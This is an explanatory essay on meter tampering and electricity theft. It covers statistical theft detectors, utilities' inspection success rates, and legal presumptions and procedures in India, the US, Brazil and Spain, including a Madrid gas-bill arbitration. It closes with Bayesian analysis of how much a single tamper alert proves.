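Bhattacharjee and Das (2018), in *Detection and Forensics against Stealthy Data Falsification in Smart Metering Infrastructure*, look for an organised attack that changes many meters a little. They avoid relying on average consumption, because it varies so much with the weather and the season that small thefts disappear in it. Their "two-tier" detector compares two kinds of average instead:

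1. Every hour, it converts each home's consumption in watts to a logarithm, which reduces the gap between large and small consumers.
2. It calculates the arithmetic mean of these values, which is the ordinary average, and the harmonic mean, which is the number of homes divided by the sum of 1 ÷ value. Low values pull the harmonic mean down more strongly.
3. At the end of the day, it divides the sum of the 24 harmonic means by the sum of the 24 arithmetic means.
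4. It compares this ratio with the ratio for the same day in earlier years. A ratio outside a safe margin is suspicious.
5. It notes how far the ratio lies above or below the margin and adds up these distances over seven days. An alarm follows only if the sum is also outside its normal range.

Suppose two homes use about 400 and 1,100 watts. The natural logarithms of these figures are about 6 and 7. Their arithmetic mean is 6.5 and their harmonic mean is about 6.46, so the ratio of the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean is 0.994. If the first home's meter then reports only 150 watts, its logarithm falls to about 5 and the ratio falls to 0.972.

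The weekly sum is meant to prevent false alarms. With 200 homes and a margin of two standard deviations, the ratio falls outside the margin on about 4% of ordinary days, or roughly 15 days a year. These ordinary deviations tend to go both ways and cancel out over the week, while a lasting attack keeps shifting the ratio in the same direction.

Bhattacharjee and Das set the limits with readings from Texas homes in 2014 and 2015 and tested them on readings from 2016. With 800 homes and no simulated attack, the detector raised one false alarm in the year. In one test with 200 homes, 40% of the meters under-reported by an average of 50 watts, and the detector detected this within ten days. But in a broader evaluation, attacks of up to 65 watts per meter could escape detection when 40% of the meters were affected. An attacker who kept to 65 watts would gain about 15 dollars a day from 80 meters.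 The method also worked on readings from Ireland.

The detector's low rate of one false alarm a year is for the whole group of 800 meters. When an alarm is raised, the company still doesn't know which meter to inspect. Bhattacharjee and Das didn't design the detector to catch a lone thief, and they leave identifying individual meters to future work.

The weekly check does not confirm an attack, although they describe it that way. A faulty software update that made 40% of the meters read 50 watts too low would lower the ratio in the same way. Their tests did not include a fault shared by many meters.

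#### A weekly comparison for one customer

The Illinois detector checks whether a customer's week contains the usual mix of low and high readings. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

1. It takes a customer's half-hourly readings from 60 past weeks and sorts them into ten ranges, from low to high consumption.
2. It calculates the share of all these readings that falls into each range. This is the baseline.
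3. It does the same for each single week, which has 336 readings, and calculates how far that week differs from the baseline.
4. It sets a limit that 95% of the past weeks stay below.
5. If a new week exceeds the limit, the detector marks it as anomalous.

The formula for the difference is:

K = sum over all ranges of p × log₂(p ÷ q)

where p is the share of the week's readings in a range and q is the baseline share. If they are equal in every range, K is 0. With just two ranges, suppose half the past readings were low and half high, but this week three quarters are low. Then K = 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19. For one customer in the study, the limit was 0.144 and a week of false readings scored 0.765.

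K doesn't depend on the order of the readings, so it stays the same when a customer falsely reports daytime consumption as cheaper night-time consumption. To detect this, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues calculate separate distributions for the expensive and cheap hours.

The researchers tested the method on 500 Irish customers, most of them households, using false readings they had designed to evade earlier detectors. They counted the detector as successful for a customer only if it caught the false readings and raised no false alarm.

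| Simulated theft | Best earlier detector | Kullback-Leibler detector |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's readings are too high | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| The thief's own readings are too low | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| The thief's consumption moves to cheaper hours | 0% | 72.8% |

This improvement is large partly because the simulated thefts were designed to evade the older methods but not the new one. The limit also produces false alerts. Since 5% of a customer's past weeks exceed it, an honest customer whose habits don't change should exceed it two or three times a year. A company with a million customers would receive about 50,000 of these false alerts a week, and the rarer theft is, the less likely any given alert is to indicate it.

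Because holidays and parties cause false alarms, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues advise companies to consider outside explanations and then check the meter before concluding anything. They leave accidental meter faults out of their model, arguing that the energy balance can easily detect them, but by their own account it can't distinguish a faulty meter from a compromised one. They also cite a study in which 99.96% of electronic meter readings were within 2% of the true value. Faults are evidently rare, but so is theft in many places, and even four bad meters in 10,000 would mean 400 in a city with a million meters.

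### What inspectors actually find

*EnThM* (2026) reports high accuracy on benchmark data for a simple statistical method that allows for daily and seasonal changes. Such tests show that a method can recognise the kind of theft its designers simulated, but not how often a technician will find a problem on site. Accuracy can also depend on details that a simulation leaves out, such as the precision of the meters. Parshall cites a simulated network of 55 customers in which a theft detector's accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.6 when the researchers replaced very precise meters with less precise ones.

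Companies' own success rates are mostly lower, and their definitions of success vary. The table gives the share of visits that succeeded by each source's definition. The percentages for Greece and for Endesa in 2024 and 2025 were calculated from published totals. Smartgridsinfo (2021), a Spanish trade news site, reported Endesa's figure for 2020.

| Inspections | What counts as a success | Share | Source |
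|---|---|---|---|
| Naturgy, customers with a contract, best result | Fraud or malfunction | 36% | Coma-Puig and Carmona |
| Naturgy, former customers without a contract, several campaigns | Fraud or malfunction | Over 50% | Coma-Puig and Carmona |
| Endesa, 2020 | Fraud | About 50% | Smartgridsinfo |
| Endesa, 2024 | Fraud | About 17% | Endesa |
| Endesa, tip-offs, 2024 | Theft | About 20% | Endesa |
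| Endesa, tip-offs, 2025 | Energy losses | About 27% | Endesa |
| CenterPoint, Texas | Confirmed case | 50–60% | Parshall |
| Greek distributor, large consumers in tourist areas | Theft | At least 17% | Parshall |

Naturgy's figures include broken meters and come from its more successful campaigns. In a later dataset from one Spanish region, about 10,500 of roughly 310,000 labelled cases were losses, or 3.4%. The dataset may include visits for other purposes, so this rate can't be taken as the average result of a fraud campaign, but it shows how selective the best campaigns were.

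The fall in the share of Endesa's inspections that found fraud, from one in two to one in six, is difficult to explain. The company made more than 600,000 inspections from 2018 to 2020, about 200,000 a year. If half had found fraud, there would have been about 100,000 cases a year, but Endesa counted a little over 300,000 in the five years to 2024, or about 60,000 a year. Either it made far fewer inspections than usual in 2020, or the 50% covers only a selected group of them. By 2024 it was making about 428,000 inspections a year, and a company that inspects more customers usually has to include less suspicious ones.

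Endesa also says that artificial intelligence has doubled the success rate of its inspections. That may be true of the inspections the software selects, but the company doesn't publish separate results for them. In 2024, inspections prompted by tip-offs from the public had a slightly higher success rate than inspections overall. The apparent rise to 27% in 2025 may only reflect a change in what Endesa counts. It now counts supply points with "energy losses", and one inspection might find several.

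A vendor to BC Hydro claimed a success rate above 80%, but it counted finding errors in BC Hydro's own data as a success, along with finding theft and unmetered use. Other companies publish only the number of thefts. Malaysia's TNB found 5,133 cases through smart meters from 2021 to 2025, and the yearly figure rose from 379 to 1,900. Without the number of inspections, it is unclear whether the rise reflects better detection, more smart meters or more inspections.

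Nearly 60% of Endesa's fraud cases are direct connections to the grid by people without a contract. In these cases, the illegal cable is enough to show theft, so the technician doesn't need to check for a faulty meter. The difficult cases are among the rest, where the customer has a contract. To show how often each outcome happens, a company would need to publish how many visits to these customers found tampering, how many found a broken meter and how many found nothing. Naturgy's technicians already record this.

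## Who must prove that a faulty meter was tampered with?

If a customer denies a technician's finding of tampering, the electricity company or the prosecution usually has to prove it. This is easier in India and several American states, where proof that somebody altered the meter or its wiring allows, or even requires, the court to infer that the customer acted dishonestly. Brazil's courts expect the company to let the customer contest the evidence. In Spain, the company can bill the customer from an estimate, but consumer arbitrators disagree about what it has to prove first.

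### A corrected bill and a penalty

If a sensor fails and the meter records only 2,000 of the 3,000 kWh a household uses in a year, the company can reasonably charge the normal price for the other 1,000 kWh. It could charge the same amount if somebody had bypassed the sensor, but a penalty also requires evidence that the customer caused the loss.

India's Electricity Act 2003 has separate procedures for assessing charges for unauthorised use (section 126) and for dealing with theft and its punishment (section 135), as Patna High Court (2026) explained in a judgment of 22 June. In that case the meter reading had risen from 59,425 kWh in January 2021 to 71,412 kWh on the day of a raid in April 2022. The increase of 11,987 kWh shows that the meter was still counting, but not whether it recorded all the electricity used.

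Under section 126, an assessing officer, who may work for the electricity company, estimates what the customer owes. The customer can object before the officer issues a final order. If nobody can establish how long the unauthorised use lasted, the officer charges for the 12 months before the inspection. The rate is twice the normal tariff, so the customer pays something close to a penalty without any finding of dishonesty.

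Theft under section 135 requires dishonesty and can lead to up to three years in prison. The Supreme Court of India (2019) ruled that the assessment and the criminal case can run at the same time, disagreeing with a High Court that had accepted the opposite argument from a company accused of theft. Because the assessment needs less proof than the criminal case, an acquittal doesn't necessarily mean that the bill was wrong. If the criminal court sets a lower civil liability than the customer has already paid, the customer gets the difference back.

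In Great Britain, whether a customer can be charged depends more on fault. According to CPAG, an anti-poverty charity, a gas supplier that wants to charge for theft must have evidence that the customer acted intentionally or with culpable negligence. This protects a tenant who moves into a home with an altered meter, but makes it harder for the supplier to recover the cost of gas that somebody used.

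### India: dishonest until proved otherwise

Under section 135, the prosecution must first prove that there was an "artificial means" of taking electricity, or a means the supplier had not authorised. The court must then presume that the consumer took the electricity dishonestly, unless the consumer proves otherwise.

A wire that carries current around the sensor should trigger the presumption of dishonesty, but a sensor that burned out by itself should not, because it is not an artificial means. Whether there was an artificial means is the first question, and it often decides the dispute because a customer who loses on it has to prove that they acted honestly.

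India's Electricity Act of 1910 contained a similar rule, but only for meters in the consumer's custody or control. An exposed hole in the meter could be enough to presume that the consumer had prevented it from registering properly, because someone could push an object through the hole to slow the disc that counted the electricity. The hole alone did not show how much electricity had gone unrecorded, but a second meter on the same line could have measured that.

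In *State (BSES YPL) vs Momin & Anr*, a Delhi case, the company manager who led the inspection produced a video, an inspection report, a list of the electrical load, a record of seized items and a bill. The company had also kept the aluminium wires. The court could check part of the manager's account against the video and the wires, but all of this evidence came from the company.

In an appeal before the Delhi High Court (2026), a lawyer for the accused challenged such evidence, arguing that the home, a hut in an informal settlement, was unlikely to contain all the equipment on the company's list, and that the accused had not signed any of the inspection team's documents. The other side relied on the presumption and said that the accused had to rebut it. The missing signatures are a weak defence on their own, because a guilty customer can also refuse to sign. An implausible equipment list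 is more serious, because it casts doubt on the team's accuracy and can inflate the estimate of the stolen electricity.

In *State v. Sharif* (2021), summarised by SCC Online, a man accused of connecting directly to the grid offered no defence evidence. The court said he could most easily have rebutted the presumption by showing that he drew his electricity through an authorised meter. He was convicted even though he had already paid the company a settlement.

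Having an authorised meter helps a customer much less if that meter has a hole in it. The customer then needs evidence of another explanation, such as an earlier complaint that the meter was damaged or a job sheet showing that a technician had opened it. The presumption in section 135 does not depend on an independent laboratory test. India's separate rules on meter testing, including state supply codes, can give customers access to an outside laboratory. A customer who suspects a fault has good reason to ask for such a test before the case reaches a criminal court.

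### Florida and the limits of a presumption

The law on utility theft in Florida, in the 2003 text from the Florida Senate, also makes an altered meter evidence against the person in possession of the property. The evidence is *prima facie*, meaning that it is enough to support a finding unless other evidence rebuts it. But the presumption applies only if three conditions are met:

- The only possible explanation for the device or alteration is a deliberate act intended to avoid payment.
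- The person charged directly benefited from the lower cost.
- The customer or recipient directly benefited from the service for at least one full billing cycle.

The first condition should exclude corrosion and a technician's mistake, but it does not establish who committed the deliberate act. A tenant whose predecessor left a bypass in the flat could meet all three conditions after a month or two without knowing the bypass was there. The rental contract and the previous tenant's electricity bills would then be useful evidence.

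Other states presume against a different person. The Tennessee Code's *Evidence of violation* (2018) presumes intent by the tenant or occupant. The Ohio Revised Code's *Tampering with utility equipment* presumes against the person who has to pay for the service, and applies to equipment that the utility has disconnected. In a rented house where the landlord pays for electricity, the Tennessee presumption could fall on the tenant and the Ohio one on the landlord.

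#### What a jury may infer

A presumption can conflict with a defendant's right to have the prosecution prove its case. Klein, an appeal judge, described a 1995 case in which the prosecution relied on a wire in a hole drilled in an electricity meter. The county court had ruled that the statute containing the presumption unconstitutionally restricted the freedom of the judge or jury deciding the facts, and the prosecution appealed.

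The US Supreme Court set out the general test in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). Police had found two large handguns in a car carrying three adult men and a 16-year-old girl. The guns were in the girl's open handbag, but New York law allowed the jury to presume that everyone in the car possessed them. The jury convicted all four. The men challenged their convictions, and the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four.

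The majority distinguished between an inference that a jury *may* draw and one that it *must* draw. The judge had told the jurors that they could ignore the presumption, so it was enough that, on the facts of the case, the people in the car more likely than not possessed the guns. The evidence as a whole still had to convince the jury of their guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If jurors must accept a presumption, the prosecution can't rely on it alone unless the proven fact is enough to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

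If a drilled meter is inside a locked house where one person has lived for ten years, a jury can reasonably infer that this person knew about the wire. The inference is much weaker if the meter is in a hallway that twenty households share. India's rule, which requires the court to presume dishonesty until the accused proves otherwise, would probably fail in an American criminal trial.

The *Ulster County* test concerns criminal cases, so states have more freedom when they impose civil penalties. The Kansas Legislature's *Presumption of violation* (2024) presumes a violation if a meter on premises the customer or user controls has been altered or bypassed so that it measures inaccurately. The customer can rebut the presumption, and no prison sentence depends on it.

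### Brazil: the customer must be able to take part

When a Brazilian electricity company suspects tampering, its inspector fills in a *Termo de Ocorrência e Inspeção* (TOI), a record of the inspection. Resolution 1000/2021 by the national electricity regulator, ANEEL (2021), requires the company to collect more evidence than the TOI. The company must also examine the customer's past consumption, and the customer can ask for a metrological examination, which tests the meter against official measurement standards.

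If the company takes the meter away for testing, it must seal the meter in a package on the spot and give the customer or whoever is present a receipt. It must also announce the time and place of the test in advance so that the customer can attend. The seal makes it harder for anyone to alter the meter on the way to the laboratory, and a customer who attends can see whether the damage looks like wear or the work of a tool.

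A company that examines a meter without inviting the customer may be unable to collect for tampering. In 2018 TJPB, the state court of Paraíba, refused to enforce a bill because there was no evidence that the company had invited the customer to the meter's examination. The court objected that the company had established the fraud and set the amount on its own. The customer did not have to prove that the meter had merely broken.

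#### When can the company cut off the supply?

In 2018, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for most non-constitutional questions, set a rule on disconnection known as Theme 699. According to a notice from OAB/MT, the Mato Grosso bar association, the rule covers debts for electricity that a meter failed to record because of fraud attributed to the customer. Before disconnecting a customer over such a debt, the company must have established the fraud in a procedure that gave the customer a full opportunity to respond.

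Even then, it can disconnect the customer only over unpaid electricity from the 90 days before it discovered the fraud. It must give notice first and disconnect the customer within 90 days of the due date. It can still sue for older debts.

For example, suppose a company claims 3,000 reais for two years of under-recording, spread evenly. Only about 375 reais of this falls within the last three months. The customer can keep the electricity on by paying that part while contesting the rest in court. This limits the pressure a company can put on someone who needs electricity but disputes the accusation.

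Theme 699 concerns fraud in the meter itself. In May 2026 the same court took up Theme 1436, on electricity allegedly diverted before it reached the meter. The STJ's notice, *Comunica afetação do Tema 1436 e determina sobrestamento* (2026), lists three questions: whether the companies' procedure gives customers a fair chance to respond, whether companies can charge an estimate when the meter recorded nothing, and, if they can, whether they may also disconnect customers who do not pay it.

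The STJ suspended related appeals in the meantime. It said it took the cases because there were many such appeals and the lower court had doubts. The existing rule does not settle them easily, because if the current bypassed the meter, the meter may work perfectly and a laboratory test is of little use. The main evidence is the illegal wire, which the company has to remove for safety, so photographs and witnesses become more important.

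A file from Prefeitura de Maracanaú, a city government in the state of Ceará, contains one company's account of such a case. The company says that a trained employee inspects the installation outside the home and fills in a TOI if they find any sign of an irregularity. In this case, it took photographs and charged the customer 1,068.73 reais for unbilled electricity. The photographs can show a diversion, but the amount charged still depends on an estimate.

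### Spain: six hours a day for a year

A Spanish company that finds tampering can cut off the supply immediately and charge for the missing electricity. The current wording of the rule, Article 87, comes from Ministerio para la Transición Ecológica y el Reto Demográfico's *Real Decreto 88/2026, de 11 de febrero* (2026). If there is no objective basis for the bill, the company uses a formula:

estimated energy = contracted power × 6 hours × 365 days

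For a home with a contracted power of 4.6 kW, this gives 10,074 kWh, nearly three times the roughly 3,500 kWh a year that Endesa's figures imply for an average household. The estimate assumes the home draws its full contracted power for six hours a day, which few households do. The formula may suit a cannabis plantation, but it can leave an ordinary family with a very large bill for a modest loss.

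In July 2025, the regulator CNMC called the existing rules meagre and said their vagueness made civil claims harder and repeatedly caused complaints. It proposed that companies first base the calculation on the customer's consumption before the fraud. If they had no such records, they could use measurements from the inspection or, if the tampering affected only one phase of a three-phase supply, readings from the other two. The 2026 decree kept the old formula.

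A contract holder is not automatically liable. The Audiencia Provincial de Cádiz's *Sentencia nº 228* (2022) concerned a homeowner whose tenant had grown cannabis with electricity that bypassed the meter. A lower court had ordered the owner to pay. The provincial court reversed that order because the owner, though responsible for the meter, had nothing to do with the illegal supply. The tenant faced a separate criminal investigation.

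Spain's penal code punishes people who *maliciously* alter a meter, normally with a fine, so an inaccurate reading caused by a broken part or an honest mistake is not enough for criminal liability.

### One disputed bill, from the visit to the award

A decision by the Madrid region's consumer arbitration body (Instituto Regional de Arbitraje de Consumo, 2026) shows how a weak inspection can lead to a large bill. The case concerned a gas meter, but the arbitrators compared the rules with those for electricity, and the questions of proof are much the same.

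On 16 December 2022, an employee of the gas distributor's contractor checked the meter of a home with three registered residents. The employee found that the meter was not working, classified it as manipulated and replaced it. The report mentioned a hole in an inner membrane. It also stated both that the meter had a metal seal and that it had no seal.

The customer had not been invited to the inspection. In January 2023 she received a bill of 3,315.29 euros for 34,194 kWh of gas, or about 3,240 cubic metres, covering the previous six months. She paid and then complained. The retailer replied that it only passed on the distributor's figures. The distributor replied that it had classified the case as tampering and that its procedure did not allow a new evaluation.

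Her earlier and later consumption made the bill look implausible:

| Period | Basis | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Old meter | 172 m³ |
| November 2019 to November 2020 | Old meter | 127 m³ |
| November 2020 to September 2021 | Old meter | 128 m³ |
| June to December 2022 | Distributor's estimate | 3,240 m³ |
| December 2022 to September 2023 | New meter | 107 m³ |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | New meter | 159 m³ |

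The distributor had applied a gas rule from 1973. The rule lets distributors estimate use at six hours a day at half the meter's rated capacity, up to 1,080 hours. The distributor charged for all 1,080 hours without explaining why. Its bill for six months covered about 20 times as much gas as the new meter later recorded in a year.

On 4 November 2024 the three arbitrators unanimously cancelled the bill and ordered the retailer to repay her within 30 days, mainly because the distributor had not followed the correct procedure. It should have asked the public authority to send an inspector, who would have invited the customer to attend and drawn up an official record. The arbitrators treated the contractor's report as evidence from one side and pointed out that the employee had worked alone and could have made the hole.

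The readings from the new meter are the most convincing evidence in her favour. If she had been hiding heavy gas use, her recorded use should have risen sharply after the replacement, unless she also began using less gas. The readings show that the bill was far too high, though they do not prove that nobody tampered with the old meter. The arbitrators estimated that at most 100 cubic metres could have gone unrecorded, which would have cost about 100 euros at the average price in the disputed bill.

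The arbitrators could have ordered her to pay that much without deciding who had made the hole. By cancelling the whole bill, they may have left some gas unpaid for. But a distributor that can always fall back on a reasonable bill has less reason to follow the inspection procedure.

#### Arbitrators who disagree

Other arbitrators might have decided differently. In March 2026 Madrid's city consumer arbitration board asked for national guidance because its panels kept reaching different results in such cases. The *Informe de la Comisión de las Juntas Arbitrales de Consumo* (2026) sets out the disagreement. Customers usually said they had first heard of the alleged fraud when they received a very high bill.

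Most of the arbitrators thought a public authority had to be involved. Even if an accredited inspection company could take its place, they wanted proof that the customer had received notice and could attend, along with the technician's name and qualifications and a description of the tampering and its effect. The minority accepted the distributor's own technical report. They thought it was only evidence for a bill and so didn't need the safeguards of an official finding.

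They also disagreed about the estimate. The majority wanted the company to explain, before using the formula, why it could not use other data. The minority replied that an explanation is usually unnecessary because tampering makes the customer's past readings unreliable. This is a fair point if the meter has under-recorded for years, but the company can wait a few months and use the readings from the new meter, as the Madrid case shows.

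The minority's most far-reaching argument was that arbitrators should not hear these cases at all, because tampering may be a crime and belongs before a criminal court. The majority answered that a company that sends a bill instead of reporting a crime has chosen to treat the matter as a civil debt. Otherwise, a company could block the customer's cheapest way to challenge the bill by accusing them of fraud.

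The national commission's guidance does not bind the arbitrators. To decide who must answer the claim, the guidance relied on a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that a retailer cannot present itself as a mere intermediary. Otherwise, the customer would have to pursue a distributor they may have no contract with.

### Who keeps the meter, and who tests it?

A laboratory can often tell a burnt component from a soldered-in wire, but only if the meter still exists and nobody has altered it since the inspection. CNMC therefore proposed that the inspection record state where the company is storing any meter it has removed. The company would have to keep the meter available until the case or complaint was closed. Customers would have ten working days to object to the bill.

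The proposed record would also describe the seals and the tampering, list everyone present and state whether the meter was still recording. Photographs would show the serial number and the time. CNMC had recommended photographs and witnesses in earlier advice. Such a record would have exposed the contradiction about the seal in the Madrid case much sooner, or prevented it.

The proposal would still leave the distributor in charge of the inspection. Neither the customer nor the regional authority would have to be present, though the authority could attend. CNMC also dropped an earlier idea to require accreditation for distributor staff who certify fraud. It argued that accreditation would cost too much and would stop technicians from acting on fraud they discovered during routine work.

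Spanish law provides for independent verifiers with no financial interest in the measurement. But by July 2025 the government had not approved the order they needed to start work, which was first drafted in 2018. Distributors were carrying out the verifications themselves under a transitional rule. CNMC acknowledged that verifiers would make the process more independent.

The proposal would also let the company charge for up to five years if nobody could establish when the fraud began. A customer with a two-month-old bypass would then have to prove that it was new. The limit for a malfunctioning meter or an administrative error was one year at the time, so the company would have a financial reason to classify an ambiguous defect as fraud.

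An independent laboratory can establish that somebody drilled a hole in the meter and measure how much the meter under-records. It usually can't identify who drilled the hole, and it may not be able to tell when. Its report is therefore more useful for correcting the bill than for deciding on a penalty.

### Should the customer have to explain?

The main argument for a presumption against the customer is that the customer controls the premises. They know who has had access to the meter and benefit from every unit it fails to record. The company rarely sees anyone tamper with the meter, so if the prosecution always needed a witness or a confession, a customer could defeat almost any case by denying knowledge of the tampering. The Upper Tribunal reasoned similarly about truck operators with AdBlue emulators.

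The argument is weaker for meters in shared hallways or street cabinets, and for people who have just moved in. It also leaves out how much the company controls. The company employs or hires the inspector, removes the meter, holds the consumption data and may also carry out the test. An honest customer can't easily prove that they did not make a hole, especially if the company has thrown the meter away.

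A presumption of dishonesty is especially risky when the damage is ambiguous. Suppose a technician mistakes a cracked component for a sign of tampering. If the court accepts this opinion as proof of tampering and then presumes that the customer did it, the technician's mistake alone is enough to hold the customer responsible.

Courts could reduce this risk by applying a presumption only if the company has preserved the meter and given the customer a real chance to have it tested independently. The Madrid distributor would not have met this condition on the evidence it gave the arbitrators. A company would meet it easily if it found a soldered bypass inside a locked house, filmed it and sent the sealed meter to an outside laboratory. It would then be reasonable to ask the occupant for an explanation.

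## How much does one alert prove when most users are honest?

When few people tamper, most alerts can be false even with a good sensor. How much an alert proves depends on how often tampering triggers it, how often other causes do, and how common tampering is. A second check helps a lot unless the same defect can make both wrong, in which case it adds very little.

### 10,000 devices and 491 alerts

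Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 devices, and 1% of users tamper with theirs in a given month. The sensor catches 95% of the tampering but also raises an alert on 4% of the other devices. These numbers, and those in later examples that build on them, are invented.

| | Devices | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 100 | 95 |
| Not tampered with | 9,900 | 396 |
| Total | 10,000 | 491 |

Only 95 of the 491 alerts (19%) are real. The other 81% are false, even though the false alarm rate, the share of honest users who trigger an alert, is 4%. A prosecutor who told a court that an alert leaves only a 4% chance of innocence would be confusing these two percentages, a mistake known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*.

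Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of an alert if somebody tampered, divided by the chance of an alert if nobody did. Here it is 0.95 ÷ 0.04, or 23.75. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the odds after the alert are 23.75 to 99, which is again a probability of 19%. The alert is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by almost 24, but the odds were very low to begin with. The same alert would be right 73% of the time if 10% of users tampered, and 2% of the time if only one in 1,000 did.

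A sign of tampering can be strong evidence even if tampering rarely produces it. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, gives the example of evidence that appears in one in 100 harmful cases and one in 1,000 harmless ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. Evidence that appears in a fifth of harmful cases and four fifths of harmless ones has a ratio of 0.25, so it points towards innocence. Few manipulated trucks may have a switch wired into the tachograph cable, but unmanipulated ones almost never do, so finding a switch is strong evidence of tampering.

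### Who supplies the numbers?

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a division of labour that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. The expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the odds before considering the evidence. An engineer can testify about how a strap sensor behaves, but usually has no special knowledge of whether a particular wearer had a reason to cut the strap.

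The likelihood ratio is also partly subjective. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) explains that in Bayesian reasoning all probabilities are personal, so the ratio expresses the weight of the evidence for the person assessing it. Two honest experts can therefore reach different ratios, and a court should ask what data each of them used.

Those data are often limited. A month-long trial in which 100 honest wearers trigger no false alarms is compatible with a false alarm rate of 3% or of 0.1%. With the other figures unchanged, 24% of alerts would be real at a 3% rate and 91% at a 0.1% rate.

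Real-world figures can't establish how much one alert proves. Chapman and Frazier reported more than 80% false positives for Chicago's ankle monitors, which looks very close to the invented example, but their figure covers every kind of alert. Electricity companies mostly confirm theft or a fault in about 17% to 60% of inspections, but they choose whom to visit based on several signs rather than a single alert. Stoneridge acknowledged false tachograph events but didn't publish how many there were, so the share of alerts that were false can't be calculated from its notices.

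### Why the second check must fail separately

Suppose the authority runs a second check on all 491 alerts, and the check confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real alerts and 20 false ones, so 81% of the remaining alerts are real. But the check also wrongly dismisses about ten real cases.

Now suppose the second check shares the first one's defect. A cracked case, for example, might disturb both the strap sensor and the proximity sensor. The check still confirms 90% of the real alerts, but also 80% of the false ones:

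| Second check | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 396 | 19% |
| Separate from the first | 86 | 20 | 81% |
| Shares the first one's defect | 86 | 317 | 21% |

The likelihood ratio of the separate check is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. For the check with the shared defect, it is 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.1. Even if each further check with the shared defect added as much evidence as the first, the authority would need 25 of them to match the separate check.

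Two good checks will often agree because both respond to real tampering, but they may also make the same mistakes. To find out, the authority has to test the second check on devices that the first has wrongly flagged. A laboratory that tested it only on healthy devices might measure a false-alarm rate of 5% and miss that the rate rises to 80% when the case is cracked.

### When the same device keeps sending alerts

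Whether a second alert from the same device is further evidence of tampering depends on why honest users' devices send alerts. Suppose the authority does nothing about the 491 devices and the people who tampered keep tampering. The next month, about 90 of their 95 devices send another alert.

If the false alerts came from random knocks, only 4% of the 396 honest users' devices, or about 16, will send another, and 85% of the repeated alerts will be real. If the false alerts came from lasting faults such as worn straps, perhaps 90% of these devices, or about 356, will send another, and only 20% of the repeated alerts will be real, hardly more than after the first month.

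*On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) analyses the same problem for accusations against employees. In one example, 2% of people are guilty, and a guilty person is ten times as likely as an innocent one to face an accusation in a given period. One accusation makes guilt 17% likely. Accusations in three separate periods make it 95% likely, provided that one accusation against an innocent person doesn't make another more likely.

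They also describe a shop employee whose cash drawer is short on five days. At first, each shortage seems 50% likely to be theft. The employer then watches the employee for a day and finds a shortage but no theft. This makes theft less likely on the other days, because something else evidently causes shortages in that shop. Similarly, an officer who traces one strap alert to a cracked clip should treat the wearer's earlier alerts as weaker evidence of tampering.

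Replacing the device helps distinguish a fault from tampering. If the alerts continue with a new strap and a new tag, a fault in the old equipment can't explain them. The wearer's home could still be causing them, as it probably was for the Chicago man whose alerts almost stopped when he moved out of a converted garage. If the alerts stop, a fault is more likely, although a wearer who was tampering may have stopped because officers had become suspicious.

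Repeated alerts can also make it likely that someone has tampered at some point without showing that they did so on a particular day. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that a guilty person can face several accusations that are all false. They think an employer may still act on the overall pattern, whereas criminal courts generally judge each charge separately. An agency could reasonably respond to a pattern of alerts with closer supervision, but a prosecutor who charges someone with cutting a strap on 3 May needs evidence about that day.

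### Finding a shared cause

An authority can compare groups of devices to find out whether many of them have the same problem. When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, models the risk of failures at power plants, it groups components that are likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The table applies this idea to tamper alerts.

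| Where the alerts cluster | Likely cause | What else to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One production batch | Defective part | A workshop that altered the devices it fitted |
| One software version | Programming error | A weakness that cheats have discovered |
| One region, several makes | Radio interference or a power cut | A local seller of tampering equipment |
| One person, even with a new device | That person's conduct | A problem in their home or vehicle |

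Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 devices run a new software version and send about 306 of the month's 491 alerts. If alerts were spread evenly, these devices would send about 49, and chance would rarely push the number above 70. Unless their users are far less honest than everyone else, the software is probably at fault.

If 1% of users tamper in both groups, the alerts have a very different meaning in each:

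| Group | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, 1,000 devices | 9.5 | 297 | 3% |
| Other versions, 9,000 devices | 85.5 | 99 | 46% |
| All devices | 95 | 396 | 19% |

An officer who relied on the overall figure of 19% would suspect people with the new version too much and everyone else too little. Identifying the defect therefore protects honest users and makes alerts from the other devices more credible.

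#### Hiding in the crowd

If the authority ignores every alert from the new version, it misses the nine or ten people in that group whose tampering the sensor detected. More people may tamper once they learn that these alerts are ignored. If 5% of the group tampered, 14% of its alerts would be real instead of 3%, but the authority would not notice the change if it had stopped checking them.

A better response is to keep the alerts and add a check unaffected by the defect. The separate check from the earlier example cuts the 306 alerts to about 23, of which 37% are real. For Stoneridge's false acceleration events, the stored speed trace can provide this check.

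### Enough to inspect, too little to punish

The same 19% can justify one decision and not another, because mistakes have different costs. Kaplow's rule for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear plant, can also help an authority decide what to do about an alert:

act if odds of tampering > harm of acting against an honest user ÷ benefit of acting against a tamperer

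Suppose a visit to an honest user does one unit of harm through wasted time and inconvenience, while catching a tamperer is worth ten. The authority should inspect if the odds of tampering are better than 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. An ordinary alert, with a 19% chance of tampering, justifies a visit, but an alert from the defective software version, at 3%, needs support from another check.

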